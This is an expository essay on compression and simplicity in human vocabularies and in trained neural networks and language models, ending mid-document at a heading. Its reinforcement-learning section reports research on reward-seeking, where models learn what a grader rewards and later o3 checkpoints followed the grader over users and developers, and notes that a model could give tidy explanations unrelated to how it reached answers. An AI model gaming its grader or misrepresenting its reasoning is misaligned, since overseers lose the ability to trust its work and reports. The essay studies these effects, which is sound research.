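A vocabulary is a lossy code. English speakers who call an object "blue" leave out which shade it is. A language with a separate word for every shade would let people be very precise but give them a great many words to learn, while a language's only colour word would be useless. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) used the information bottleneck to study how well real languages balance precision against simplicity.

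The main data came from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrial societies named 330 coloured chips. In the model, a speaker sees a chip and forms a slightly blurred impression that covers its colour and similar shades. She then says a word, and a listener works out as much as possible about the colour from it. The complexity of the vocabulary is the mutual information between the speaker's impressions and her words. Its accuracy is the mutual information between the words and the colours.

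Suppose there are only four shades, two reds and two blues, and all are equally common. A speaker never confuses a red with a blue, but when she sees one of the reds, she can be only 60% sure which one it is, and the same goes for the blues. Three possible vocabularies then compare as follows:

| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One word for the reds and one for the blues | 1 bit | 1 bit |
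| Two words, each for one red and one blue | 1 bit | 0.03 bits |
| A word for each shade | 2 bits | 1.03 bits |

The first two are equally complex, but the second is almost useless. The last is only slightly more accurate than the first, for an extra bit of complexity. It would be worth having only if a bit of accuracy mattered about 34 times as much as a bit of complexity.

Zaslavsky and colleagues repeated this calculation for the 330 chips to find the greatest accuracy that any vocabulary could achieve at each level of complexity. Real languages came close to this limit, with an average shortfall of 0.18 bits. The results fit a trade-off in which a bit of accuracy counts for only about 3% more than a bit of complexity. To check that the test wasn't too easy, the researchers compared each language with 39 altered versions, made by shifting its colour categories around the colour wheel.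 They found that 93% of the real languages did better than all of their altered versions.

The ideal vocabularies also looked similar to the real ones, with one exception. When there are very few words, the ideal vocabularies have a separate category for yellow before they have ones for black, white and red, but real languages with few colour words have terms for black, white and red and no dominant yellow category. The fit also depends partly on how often people need to mention each colour, which the researchers estimated from the naming data. To avoid circularity, they tested the estimate on languages they had not used to make it. When they instead assumed that people mention all colours equally often, the ideal vocabularies resembled the real ones much less.

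A more serious objection is that many vocabularies that no known language uses would be just as efficient. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 800 artificial vocabularies by choosing colours at random and letting each word cover the shades around one of them. All the vocabularies were close to the limit, and they tended to be more efficient than the real languages, yet 38% looked unlike any language in the survey.

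Being near the limit therefore seems to require little more than giving similar colours the same name. Vocabularies that divided colours into equal bands by hue alone, ignoring lightness, did noticeably worse, so the requirement isn't entirely trivial. But efficiency can't explain why people have the colour words they do, because many other sets of words would be just as efficient. The altered versions in the earlier test were probably too weak a comparison, because shifting a vocabulary that suits the irregular shape of human colour perception will usually make it worse.

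### Words for relatives

Kinship terms vary widely across languages. English uses "brother" for both older and younger brothers, while Vietnamese distinguishes older siblings from younger ones, and Tagalog has a single word, *kapatid*, for brothers and sisters. In *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles*, Kemp and Regier (2012) concluded that the world's kinship systems achieve a nearly optimal balance between being simple and being informative.

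They measured simplicity by the smallest number of rules needed to define all the terms from basic ideas such as parent, older and female. To measure informativeness, they calculated how much uncertainty a term leaves about which relative the speaker means, giving more weight to relatives people mention often. If people mention older brothers, younger brothers, older sisters and younger sisters equally often, *kapatid* leaves four possibilities, or 2 bits of uncertainty. "Brother" leaves 1 bit, and a separate word for each of the four would leave none. If a tenth of all mentions of relatives are of siblings, replacing *kapatid* with "brother" and "sister" saves an average of 0.1 bits per mention and makes the system slightly more complex. A language gains much less by splitting its word for second cousins, whom people rarely mention.

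Levinson (2012), in *Kinship and Human Thought*, reports that Kemp and Regier compared 487 real kinship systems with about 10⁵⁵ possible ways to group 56 relatives, and that the real ones are among the tiny fraction that are both simple and informative. But he doubts how much this shows, because existing systems may largely descend from one another. If a few early languages happened to have efficient systems, hundreds of later ones could have inherited them, so the 487 systems are weaker evidence than 487 independent cases would be. Social arrangements also matter, since societies with clans traced through mothers tend to have what anthropologists call Crow systems, while those with clans traced through fathers tend to have their mirror images, Omaha systems. These should be about equally simple, so simplicity can hardly explain which one a society has.

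The method used for colours doesn't work well for relatives. As Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025) explain in *On the Optimality of Discrete Object Naming*, people may confuse two shades of red, but they don't confuse their mother with their uncle. If the speaker in the example of the four shades could always tell them apart, the vocabulary that groups each red with a blue would provide 1 bit of accuracy for 1 bit of complexity, as the sensible one does. Every possible vocabulary would then be on the limit, including one that used the same word for mothers and nephews.

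Le and colleagues propose a different measure of lost information, but it also rates any vocabulary as optimal if listeners interpret it in the best possible way. Such a measure can show whether people use their words well, but not whether the words themselves are good. A single word for both mothers and nephews is inefficient because it is awkward to define from ideas like parent and female. Kemp and Regier's result therefore depends on whether people think about relatives in those terms, just as Feldman's depends on "and", "or" and "not".

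### Memory, learning and communication

The evidence that people compress is strongest for long sequences, where the effect is large, grows with the amount people have to remember, and held up against several rival measures. The evidence is weaker for categories. People clearly find some rules easier than others, but no single measure of length explains the order of difficulty. The vocabularies people use are efficient, but many possible vocabularies that nobody uses are efficient too.

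Limited memory is the obvious reason people compress a sequence of 16 tones, since they stop relying on compression when there are only six. It is a less convincing explanation for vocabulary, because an adult who knows tens of thousands of words could easily remember another twenty for colours. But children in each generation have to learn such words from a limited number of examples.

Experiments suggest that learning makes languages simpler but not more informative. *Simple kinship systems are more learnable* reports three experiments with invented languages, in which people learned simple kinship systems more easily than complicated ones. Their mistakes tended to make a system simpler and less informative. If nothing opposed this tendency, a language would eventually lose useful distinctions, so something else must preserve them, most likely the need to be understood.

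Carlsson and colleagues tested this by simulating generations of speakers and listeners with small neural networks. Each new speaker learned colour words from examples produced by the previous one. The speaker and listener then played a game in which the listener picked out a colour from its name. When the networks only learned and never played the game, their vocabularies became too simple, and about 6% had a single word for all colours. Networks that only played the game, with no later generations to teach, developed vocabularies more complex than those of the surveyed languages. Networks that did both developed vocabularies within the human range.

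The researchers also started some simulations with the 302 random vocabularies that were efficient but unlike any human one. After generations of learning and communication, these had become slightly more efficient and more like real languages, a change that efficiency alone can't explain. Most of the simulated three-word vocabularies also resembled real ones, which the ideal vocabularies of that size don't. The simulated speakers had no rule that penalised complexity, so the preference for simple vocabularies came from having to learn from examples. This fits Queloz and Beckmann's suggestion that the need to teach favours short models.

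Neural networks that communicate can develop efficient colour vocabularies. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, attribute this to words being discrete, which forces speakers to divide a continuous range of colours into categories. But their networks didn't always develop the same categories as people. Human colour words may therefore be efficient because of conditions that any speakers would face, while the particular categories may depend more on how people see colours and pass on their words.

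## Whether training pushes a language model toward a compact model

People have limited memory and must learn most things from a few examples, so they have reasons to prefer short descriptions. A language model's training loss creates no such preference, because it counts the bits needed to encode the data using the model but not the bits needed to describe the model itself. Suppose two networks predict a set of exercises about falling stones equally well, but one has learned the square-root rule and the other has stored a long table of heights and times. Their losses are the same, however many more bits the table takes. If training nonetheless tends to produce compact models, something other than the loss must be the cause.

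### Counting the weights

*Language Modeling Is Compression*, a Google DeepMind paper, reports compression rates with and without counting the model's weights. At two bytes per weight, the 70 billion weights of the largest Chinchilla take up 140 GB, while the Wikipedia file it compressed is 1 GB. The last column below extends the calculation to 6 TB of text, roughly the amount DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. It assumes the models would compress the rest of the text as well as they compress Wikipedia.

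| Compressor | Size of weights | 1 GB, without weights | 1 GB, with weights | 6 TB, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2 (used by 7zip) | None | 23.0% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 2 GB | 11.3% | 211.3% | 11.3% |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 14 GB | 10.2% | 1,410.2% | 10.4% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 140 GB | 8.3% | 14,008.3% | 10.6% |

If its weights are counted, the largest model's compressed version of the 1 GB file is 140 times as big as the original. For the 6 TB, the weights add far less relative to the size of the text, but still enough to put the 7-billion-weight model slightly ahead. Going from 7 billion weights to 70 billion adds 126 GB to the model and saves only 19 MB per gigabyte of text, so the larger model needs about 6.6 TB of text to make up for its size. Judged by training loss alone, the larger model would be better on any amount of text.

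The team found the same trade-off in small networks that it trained on Wikipedia. Each amount of data had a best network size, beyond which the extra weights took up more space than they saved. This best size grew with the amount of data. A network with 3.2 million weights compressed the 1 GB file to 17.7% of its original size, counting the weights, which was far better than any Chinchilla model.

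Two bytes per weight may greatly overstate how much data is needed to describe the model. A file of weights is hard to compress (gzip reduced one network's weights only to 92% of their original size), but not necessarily because the weights are full of knowledge. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them probably remain in the trained weights without affecting the predictions much. A sender could replace those traces with a short program that generates the same random numbers.

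### A code that sends no weights

In prequential coding, the sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training program. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the untrained network's poor predictions. Both then train on that batch, which gives them identical, slightly better networks to use for the next one. By the end, the receiver has all the data and the trained network, although the sender never sent the weights.

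In the biased coin example, suppose both sides agree to give heads a probability of one half at first, and (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. The first flip takes 1 bit. If it lands heads, the probability of heads rises to two thirds, so another head takes only 0.58 bits. A run of 900 heads and 100 tails, in any order, takes about 474 bits, the same as when the sender states the bias first. The 5 bits that described the model in that case are now extra bits used on the early flips, while the predictions were poor.

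Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier applied prequential coding to neural networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018). In one task, they encoded the correct labels of 60,000 handwritten digits, given the pictures. Listing the labels takes about 199,000 bits. Writing out the network's weights would take millions of bits, but the prequential code took only about 4,100. A network with far more weights than examples can therefore provide a very short code if it learns quickly.

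Pre-training goes through most of its text only once, so the losses along the way add up to the length of a prequential code for that text. Training doesn't minimise this total directly, since each step only lowers the loss on the current batch. But developers shorten the code when they choose network designs and learning rates that bring the loss down faster. So there is some pressure towards a short overall description, mostly from the developers' choices.

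The prequential code can be longer than a list of the weights when a model trains on a lot of text. Suppose a model with 8 billion weights trains on 15 trillion tokens, and its loss during training averages 0.05 bits per token above its final value. The excess comes to about 94 GB, nearly six times the 16 GB that the weights take up.

People are under much more pressure to learn quickly than language models are. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models train on more language than a person hears in 200 lifetimes. A child has to learn to talk from far fewer examples.

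### How much the weights can hold

A network of fixed size can store only a limited amount of information. John Morris and colleagues measured that limit in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training language models on random strings of tokens. These strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight, and doubling the number of bits used to represent each weight raised this figure only slightly.

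At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens of about 4 bytes each, the text comes to 60 TB. Even if a good compressor reduced the text to a tenth of its size, the model could store less than a thousandth of the result, so it can't be a table of everything in its training text.

But a limit of 28.8 billion bits leaves plenty of room for very large tables of memorised answers alongside general rules. At the rate Chinchilla compresses Wikipedia, an 80,000-word novel takes about 300,000 bits, so the limit is enough for about 96,000 novels.

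A limit on capacity affects what a model learns only when space is short. Then the loss is lowest if each stored bit goes where it saves the most bits of text. If the birth year of a little-known chemist takes 30 bits to store and saves 10 bits on each of three pages, it saves one bit for each bit stored. The law of fall takes about 100 bits, and if it saves 6.6 bits in each of 10,000 exercises, it saves 660 bits for each bit stored. A software licence might take 10,000 bits, but if a million files contain it word for word, storing it saves nearly a million bits for each bit stored. Limited capacity therefore favours whatever the text uses most often, whether a law of physics or a block of legal boilerplate.

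Limited memory is also one of the four pressures that Queloz and Beckmann describe in people. Developers can always relax this limit for a language model by building a bigger network, but nobody can memorise 96,000 novels.

Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. This is the closest thing in ordinary training to an explicit penalty on the model's description length. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that researchers often use the size of a network's weights as a rough measure of its complexity. But weight decay penalises large weights rather than long descriptions, so a long table made of many small weights could add very little to the penalty.

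### Simple functions come first

Networks also tend to learn simple patterns even when they could learn complicated ones. Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied this in small networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and answer yes or no. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, almost all of which have no pattern. A function picked at random is almost never simple, but a network with random weights often computes a simple function, because many different settings of the weights compute the same one.

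For these networks, each extra bit of complexity roughly halves the chance that random weights will produce a given function. Solomonoff's ideal predictor weights programs in the same way. The number of possible functions roughly doubles with each extra bit, so an untrained network gives each level of complexity about the same total probability. The training data then determine which functions remain. When the researchers weakened the bias toward simplicity by changing the range of the starting weights, the networks became worse at learning simple functions.

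A network's design and starting weights can produce a preference for short descriptions, even when the loss doesn't penalize complexity. But these networks are tiny, and simplicity in a function of seven inputs may have little to do with what is simple for a model that processes English.

The preference also depends on how much data there is. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it followed MDL. For N examples, a rule that takes L bits to describe and wastes D bits per example has a cost of

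L + N · D.

As with the coin, a longer and more accurate rule becomes worthwhile once there is enough data.

They tested this with pictures of handwritten digits, in which a network had to decide whether each digit was above or below 5. The digit's shape determined the answer. Its colour also tended to go with the answer, but how closely depended on which of several sources the picture came from. Finally, each picture had a small watermark that identified its source. A network could use the colour alone, or the shape alone, or it could memorise the watermarks and so learn how much to rely on the colour. With invented costs, the options might compare as follows:

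| Rule | Bits to describe it | Bits wasted per picture | Total for 1,000 pictures | Total for 20,000 | Total for 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 50 | 0.5 | 550 | 10,050 | 100,050 |
| Shape | 2,000 | 0.1 | 2,100 | 4,000 | 22,000 |
| Shape, colour and watermark | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |

The rule with the shortest total length changes from colour to shape at 4,875 pictures, and from shape to the full combination of features at 100,000. Marty and colleagues report that trained networks moved through the features in the order the theory predicts. More data therefore helps at first, because shape, which works everywhere, replaces the colour shortcut. Past a certain point more data can do harm, because a network that relies on watermarks may fail on pictures from a new source.

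One part of the test is somewhat circular. Marty and colleagues estimate the length of each rule by prequential coding, which counts a rule as short if a learner picks it up quickly. They acknowledge that this length depends on the learner. Their result usefully predicts when a network will switch features, but it is weaker evidence that networks prefer rules that are short by an independent standard.

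Language models are trained on so much data that this kind of simplicity bias permits very complicated models. With 15 trillion tokens, a rule that takes a million bits to describe is worth having if it saves one bit in every 15 million tokens. Even a learner that followed MDL exactly would learn an enormous model of the web. It might also learn details beyond the equivalent of the digit's shape. For example, a model that can tell from a page's style which website it came from can predict that site's usual mistakes, which lowers the loss without improving the model's knowledge of the facts.

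People also have a simplicity bias, as Feldman's experiments with categories suggest, but they learn from much less data than language models do. By the same formula, people should stop at the simple rule more often, which can help or hurt them.

### A short rule can be the wrong one

A preference for short rules helps only if the right rule is among the shortest that fit. Yang and colleagues examine how this preference can fail when a language model solves a problem in steps. One of their examples is to double 2, square the result and add 1, keeping only the last digit at each step. The steps give 4, then 6, then 7.

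They compare two ways of training a model on such problems. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, the model reads everything written so far before producing each token. A recursive model works on each smaller problem separately, without the earlier text, and returns only the answer to the main calculation. On new problems like those in training, the recursive model needed fewer examples to do well, but the ordinary model caught up. On problems whose written solutions were only modestly longer than those in training, the ordinary model's accuracy collapsed, while the recursive model stayed accurate on much longer ones.

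The ordinary model could have learned the correct rule, but it could also have learned shorter ones. For example, an earlier intermediate answer might still be in its input and happen to equal the final answer in every training problem. Copying that number then fits all the training data and is simpler than doing the arithmetic. The recursive model can't learn this shortcut because its input never includes that number.

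A standard result about MDL explains why more data of the same kind doesn't help. If a learner picks the shortest rule that fits n examples exactly, and the rule takes ℓ bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples of the same kind is at most

(ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed maximum error rate is 7% for a correct rule of 1,000 bits and 2% for a shortcut of 300 bits. The shortcut can have the better guarantee because the guarantee covers only problems of the same kind as the examples. Yang and colleagues prove that a model can be perfect on complete solutions like those in training and still fail when it has to solve one of the smaller problems alone.

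This is the same difficulty as with the tenth-degree polynomial and the cats photographed indoors. Students sometimes make this mistake too, when they learn to recognise a type of exam question without learning the subject. A teacher who suspects this can ask the student to explain the method, and the student knows this might happen, but the pre-training loss includes no similar check.

### Limited computing time

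A limit on computing can instead push a model towards a longer description. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts from several facts that look paradoxical in ordinary information theory. For instance, the program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone. The rules and the training method are short, so the trained network contains hardly any information by Kolmogorov's measure. Yet its weights fill a large file, and it plays better than any human.

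Conway's Game of Life makes this easier to see. It takes place on a grid of cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. These rules determine everything that happens, but they produce objects that are hard to guess from reading them, such as the glider, a group of five cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

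Suppose a learner sees a grid of a million cells and has to predict how it will look 400 steps later. With unlimited time, it could apply the rules to every cell 400 times, for a total of 400 million updates. If it has to answer quickly, it does better to recognise the gliders and move each one 100 cells along its diagonal, as long as nothing is in the way. To predict other parts of the grid, it would also need to know which shapes stay still, which blink and what happens when two collide. This catalogue is much longer than the rules that generated the data, but the learner can use it in the time available.

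Finzi and colleagues define a measure called epiplexity for what a learner with limited time can extract from data. It is based on the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, among those the learner has time to use. The epiplexity is the number of bits needed to describe that model, and the time-bounded entropy is the number needed to describe the data given the model. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program whose output no fast predictor can distinguish from coin flips. For this learner, its output is therefore nearly all entropy and has almost no epiplexity, though its Kolmogorov complexity is low. Data from the Game of Life can have high epiplexity, because there is a lot to learn that makes prediction faster.

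A simple way to estimate epiplexity is to train a network and add up how far the loss was above its final value at each point in training. This sum is the excess in the prequential code, and it is high for data from which a network keeps learning for a long time. The estimate is rough, since in the run of 15 trillion tokens imagined earlier, the excess was 94 GB, more than the weights could hold. Finzi and colleagues also use a more rigorous method that compares two networks, one of which learns from the other. They caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model takes from the data, not whether that structure is useful for any particular task.

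This matters for language models because a transformer performs a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. It can't work out everything from first principles each time, so it may do better to store conclusions that it could in principle derive. Mach praised tables of logarithms for the same reason. Letting a model write out intermediate steps gives it more computation and should reduce the need to store conclusions, but it risks the shortcuts that Yang and colleagues describe.

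People face a similar limit, so knowing only the rules of chess isn't enough to understand the game well. A good definition of understanding therefore has to allow for longer models when they save time. Wilkenfeld's can, because it depends on what a person can generate.

### What the representations leave out

The measures so far concern what a network's weights store. Conklin and colleagues used the information bottleneck to study how compactly a network represents the text it is currently reading. They measured how much information the network's internal activity contains about the preceding text, which they call complexity, and about the text that follows, which they call expressivity.

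Suppose the last word was either "Monday" or "Tuesday", with equal probability, and the same words tend to follow both. A network that records which day it was uses 1 bit of complexity and gains no expressivity. It would predict just as well without that bit if it treated the two words alike.

Conklin and colleagues tracked OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, during training by measuring its internal activity on 10,000 samples of web text. At first, the activity became more informative about the following text. Later, the model discarded information about the preceding text, and the two amounts of information moved closer together as the loss levelled off. Models with fewer than 7 billion weights compressed little in this later stage. Across six families of open models, those that held more information about the following text relative to the preceding text tended to do better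 on six benchmarks.

The result suggests that next-word prediction leads large networks to drop irrelevant details, although the loss doesn't penalise keeping them. Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that networks first fit their data and then compress it. Other researchers disputed this, finding that in simple networks the compression stage could depend on the type of function applied inside each unit, and that networks could generalise without it. Conklin and colleagues extend the evidence to full-sized language models.

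Their claim that the models compress optimally is too strong, however. They compare each model with the line where complexity equals expressivity, which they note is generally a looser limit than the true information bottleneck. Most longer passages occur too rarely for reliable counts, so for most of their results they describe the text on each side by a single token. But a network's activity depends on everything it has read, so it can carry information about the next token that the last token alone does not, and with single-token labels the line isn't a strict limit.

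A very long model can also produce compact representations. A librarian could use an index of a million cards to sort every book into one of ten categories. Each category takes only about 3.3 bits to state, but the index takes far more. Similarly, a network might need billions of weights to work out which details of a text it can ignore.

Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues used the same method to show that colour vocabularies are nearly efficient, so the comparison with people is closer here than elsewhere. But many colour vocabularies that no language uses were nearly efficient too, so a model near the limit could be keeping very different distinctions from the ones people would keep.

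### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning replaces the text with a reward, so the loss no longer measures even how many bits the text takes to encode given the model. In the essay *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin describes this as a change of target. Pre-training favors details that help predict the next token, while training on people's preferences favors details that help produce a response people prefer. The research paper measures how much a model's internal activity reveals about such preferences, and across 47 models this measure had a correlation of 0.76 with benchmark performance.

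Teun van der Weij and colleagues, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), ask why some traits become more common during this stage. They introduce a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait spread. A simple model from population genetics conveys the basic idea. If a fraction p of a model's answers have some trait, and the trait raises the average reward by s, the fraction grows at a rate proportional to

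p(1 − p) · s.

Suppose a model double-checks its arithmetic in 10% of its answers and doing so raises the reward. The habit will spread about 90 times as fast as it would if the model double-checked in only 0.1% of its answers. If the model never double-checked, the reward would have nothing to reinforce.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same idea to real training. The developers used how common each behaviour was before reinforcement learning, and how much reward it brought, to predict how a model's behaviour would change. A related equation predicts larger gains when the rewards for the model's answers to the same question vary more. After the developers fitted the equation's one constant to a single run, its predictions for 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

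These equations don't include description length, but varied training may still favour compact solutions indirectly. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task, with 100 updates for each. A trick that works on one kind of task gets support from 100 updates, while a strategy that works on all of them gets support from 10,000. A single strategy is also shorter to describe than 100 separate tricks.

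The strategy that training favors may have little to do with the tasks, though. Finding out what the grader rewards and providing it works on almost every task. *Physics of RL*, which studies a simple mathematical model of reinforcement learning, also leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Like copying the visible number, reward-seeking is a short rule that fits the training and can fail outside it.

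The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and the later versions followed the grader more. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) described an attempt to repeat this with the open model Olmo 3 and reported no such effect. The two models were trained differently, so the second result doesn't refute the first, but it suggests that reward-seeking isn't inevitable.

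Reinforcement learning may also add surprisingly little to the number of bits needed to describe the model. If a grader marks each attempt only as right or wrong, the mark provides at most 1 bit, so a million attempts provide at most 125 kilobytes. Consistent with this, *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that a rank-1 part of the change in the weights accounted for more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning. A rank-1 matrix is a grid of numbers that we can rebuild by multiplying one column by one row. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-1 change needs only 8,192 numbers, while the full change needs nearly 17 million.

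A change that takes few bits to describe can still have large effects, because it builds on everything the weights already contain, and the resulting behaviour may not be simple. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that reinforcement learning should start with simple, low-reward strategies and move to more complex, higher-reward ones. In a small simulated grid, an agent's strategies developed this way, in sudden steps. As with the coloured digits, simplicity affects the order in which solutions appear, and a longer solution takes over once it performs well enough to justify its complexity.

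Training on people's preferences resembles one of the social pressures on human understanding, the need to convince others. A model earns more reward if raters like its explanations, and people tend to like explanations that rest on a few clear principles. But raters see only the text. A doctor who can state a principle has at least learned it, whereas a model could learn to produce a short, clear explanation while still reaching its answer by a long, unrelated procedure.

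Language models have an even weaker counterpart to people's need to teach. The simulated speakers in Carlsson and colleagues' experiments developed simple colour vocabularies because each generation had to learn from a limited number of examples. Developers can copy a trained model's weights exactly, so its knowledge can pass to another machine without being short enough to explain.

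## What structure trained predictors have found

Training can favour a short rule or a long collection of special cases, so researchers have to examine a trained network to find out which it has learned. This is easiest when they already know the rules behind the data, as they do for planetary orbits, board games and arithmetic.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits well also learns Newton's law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and wrote the planets' positions at regular intervals as sequences of tokens. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that every planet stays where it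 is.

The force between a star and a planet is proportional to m₁m₂/r² under Newton's law, where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. If the network calculated orbits from this law, it should need very few examples to learn to output the force. To test this, the researchers trained it further on the orbits of our solar system, with the correct force given at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force poorly at the others.

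They then trained it to output the size of the force in thousands of simulated solar systems, and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. For one sample of solar systems, the program found

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

in which the distance doesn't appear at all. Four other samples gave four different formulas, all equally absurd. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

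Part of this test was very hard to pass because the planets' masses varied by a factor of 10,000 but had almost no effect on their orbits in the simulation. The network could learn about a planet's mass only from two sample forces that the researchers supplied for each new orbit. This difficulty doesn't explain the poor results for our own solar system, though, because there the researchers scaled the forces so that the masses didn't matter. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and again got a nonsensical formula.

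Three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did badly on a similar task. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without being told that these numbers were forces, and had to predict the force at the others. The training text of all three must have included Newton's law many times, so they presumably could have stated it, but they mostly didn't apply it. Newer models may do better.

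### Respecting and distinguishing states

The force test depends on a single quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. They train a network further on many small sets of invented data that follow the rules of a given world. They then check whether its guesses about new cases also follow those rules.

The simplest world tested is a row of positions, which MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) compares to a row of lily pads. A frog moves along the pads, calling out "right", "left" or "stay", and a network first learns to predict the next call. If the frog starts on the first pad, both "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" leave it on the second.

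The researchers then give each pad a label of 0 or 1 at random. They train the network on 100 sequences of calls, each with the label of the pad where the frog ends up, and ask it to label other sequences. They repeat this with 100 random sets of labels, and calculate two scores:

- **Respecting states** measures how consistently the network gives the same label to two sequences that end on the same pad.
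- **Distinguishing states** measures how often it gives different labels to sequences that end on different pads.

Both scores are needed because a network that always output 1 would score perfectly on respecting states without distinguishing any. The researchers scale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

With five pads, a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both did better with fewer pads. The call each network gave the highest probability was always legal, but that is easy to achieve because "stay" is legal on every pad.

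For orbits, where positions and speeds vary continuously, the researchers compared the network's predictions across similar and different states. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones. The researchers conclude that the network relied on separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the earlier study had encoded positions. That study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. Every token's embedding starts out random, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501 and far from bin 10.

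To test how well the network had encoded the planet's position, Liu and colleagues looked for the linear function of the embeddings that best recovered the true coordinates. The function accounted for about 86% of the variation, but this was still inaccurate enough to turn a circular orbit into four fuzzy clouds of points. A network that can't locate a planet accurately can't calculate its distance from the star, so it can't calculate the force either.

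In smaller experiments with one coordinate that swings back and forth, the unexplained share of the variation was roughly

0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Prediction did teach the networks which positions were close together, but it did so slowly.

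Liu and colleagues then gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This let small errors build up when the network predicted many steps from its own earlier predictions, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew off. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network much better at recovering from these errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the networks that used bins.

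What the network calculated internally depended on how many past positions it could use. The researchers measured how well linear functions of its internal activity recovered the force and the dimensions of the ellipse, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Past positions available | Ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

With a long window, the network worked like Kepler, by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing it. With only two positions, it worked more like Newton. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

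2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms amount to "it moves as far as it did last time", and the force determines the rest. The high score for force is less surprising given that adding and subtracting three successive positions gives the acceleration. A network that has two positions and accurately predicts the third therefore almost has to contain the acceleration.

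Liu and colleagues, rather than the training loss, pushed the network towards Newton's law. They chose a window of two positions because they already knew that the law needs only two. Networks with longer windows made more accurate predictions, so the loss favoured the other solution.

However, the network with the long window learned to fit ellipses without being told to, and an ellipse is an excellent short description of these data. Every simulated planet started at its closest point to the same sun, so three numbers (the ellipse's size, shape and orientation) determined its whole path. Newton's theory is longer, but it also covers falling balls, tides and the planets' pulls on one another, none of which were in either team's training data. The result therefore supports the claim that prediction can lead a network to a compact model, although this model described the orbits it had seen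 and didn't extend to the other problems that people can solve with Newton's law.

A short window wouldn't have solved the original problem either. Vafa and colleagues gave their stars different masses, and two positions of a planet can be used to calculate its speed but not the mass of its star. A network would need at least one more position to work out how strongly the star pulls. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (Wang, Cai and Hong, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In its example, a point moves round a circle and the network sees only its horizontal position. The point has the same horizontal position on the way up as on the way down, so one observation doesn't show which way it is moving. The average squared error 16 steps ahead was 0.778 when the network saw only the latest observation and 0.056 when it saw the last eight. How much of the past a network needs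 depends on the world it is predicting, so choosing the window requires knowing that world fairly well.

### A board that nobody described

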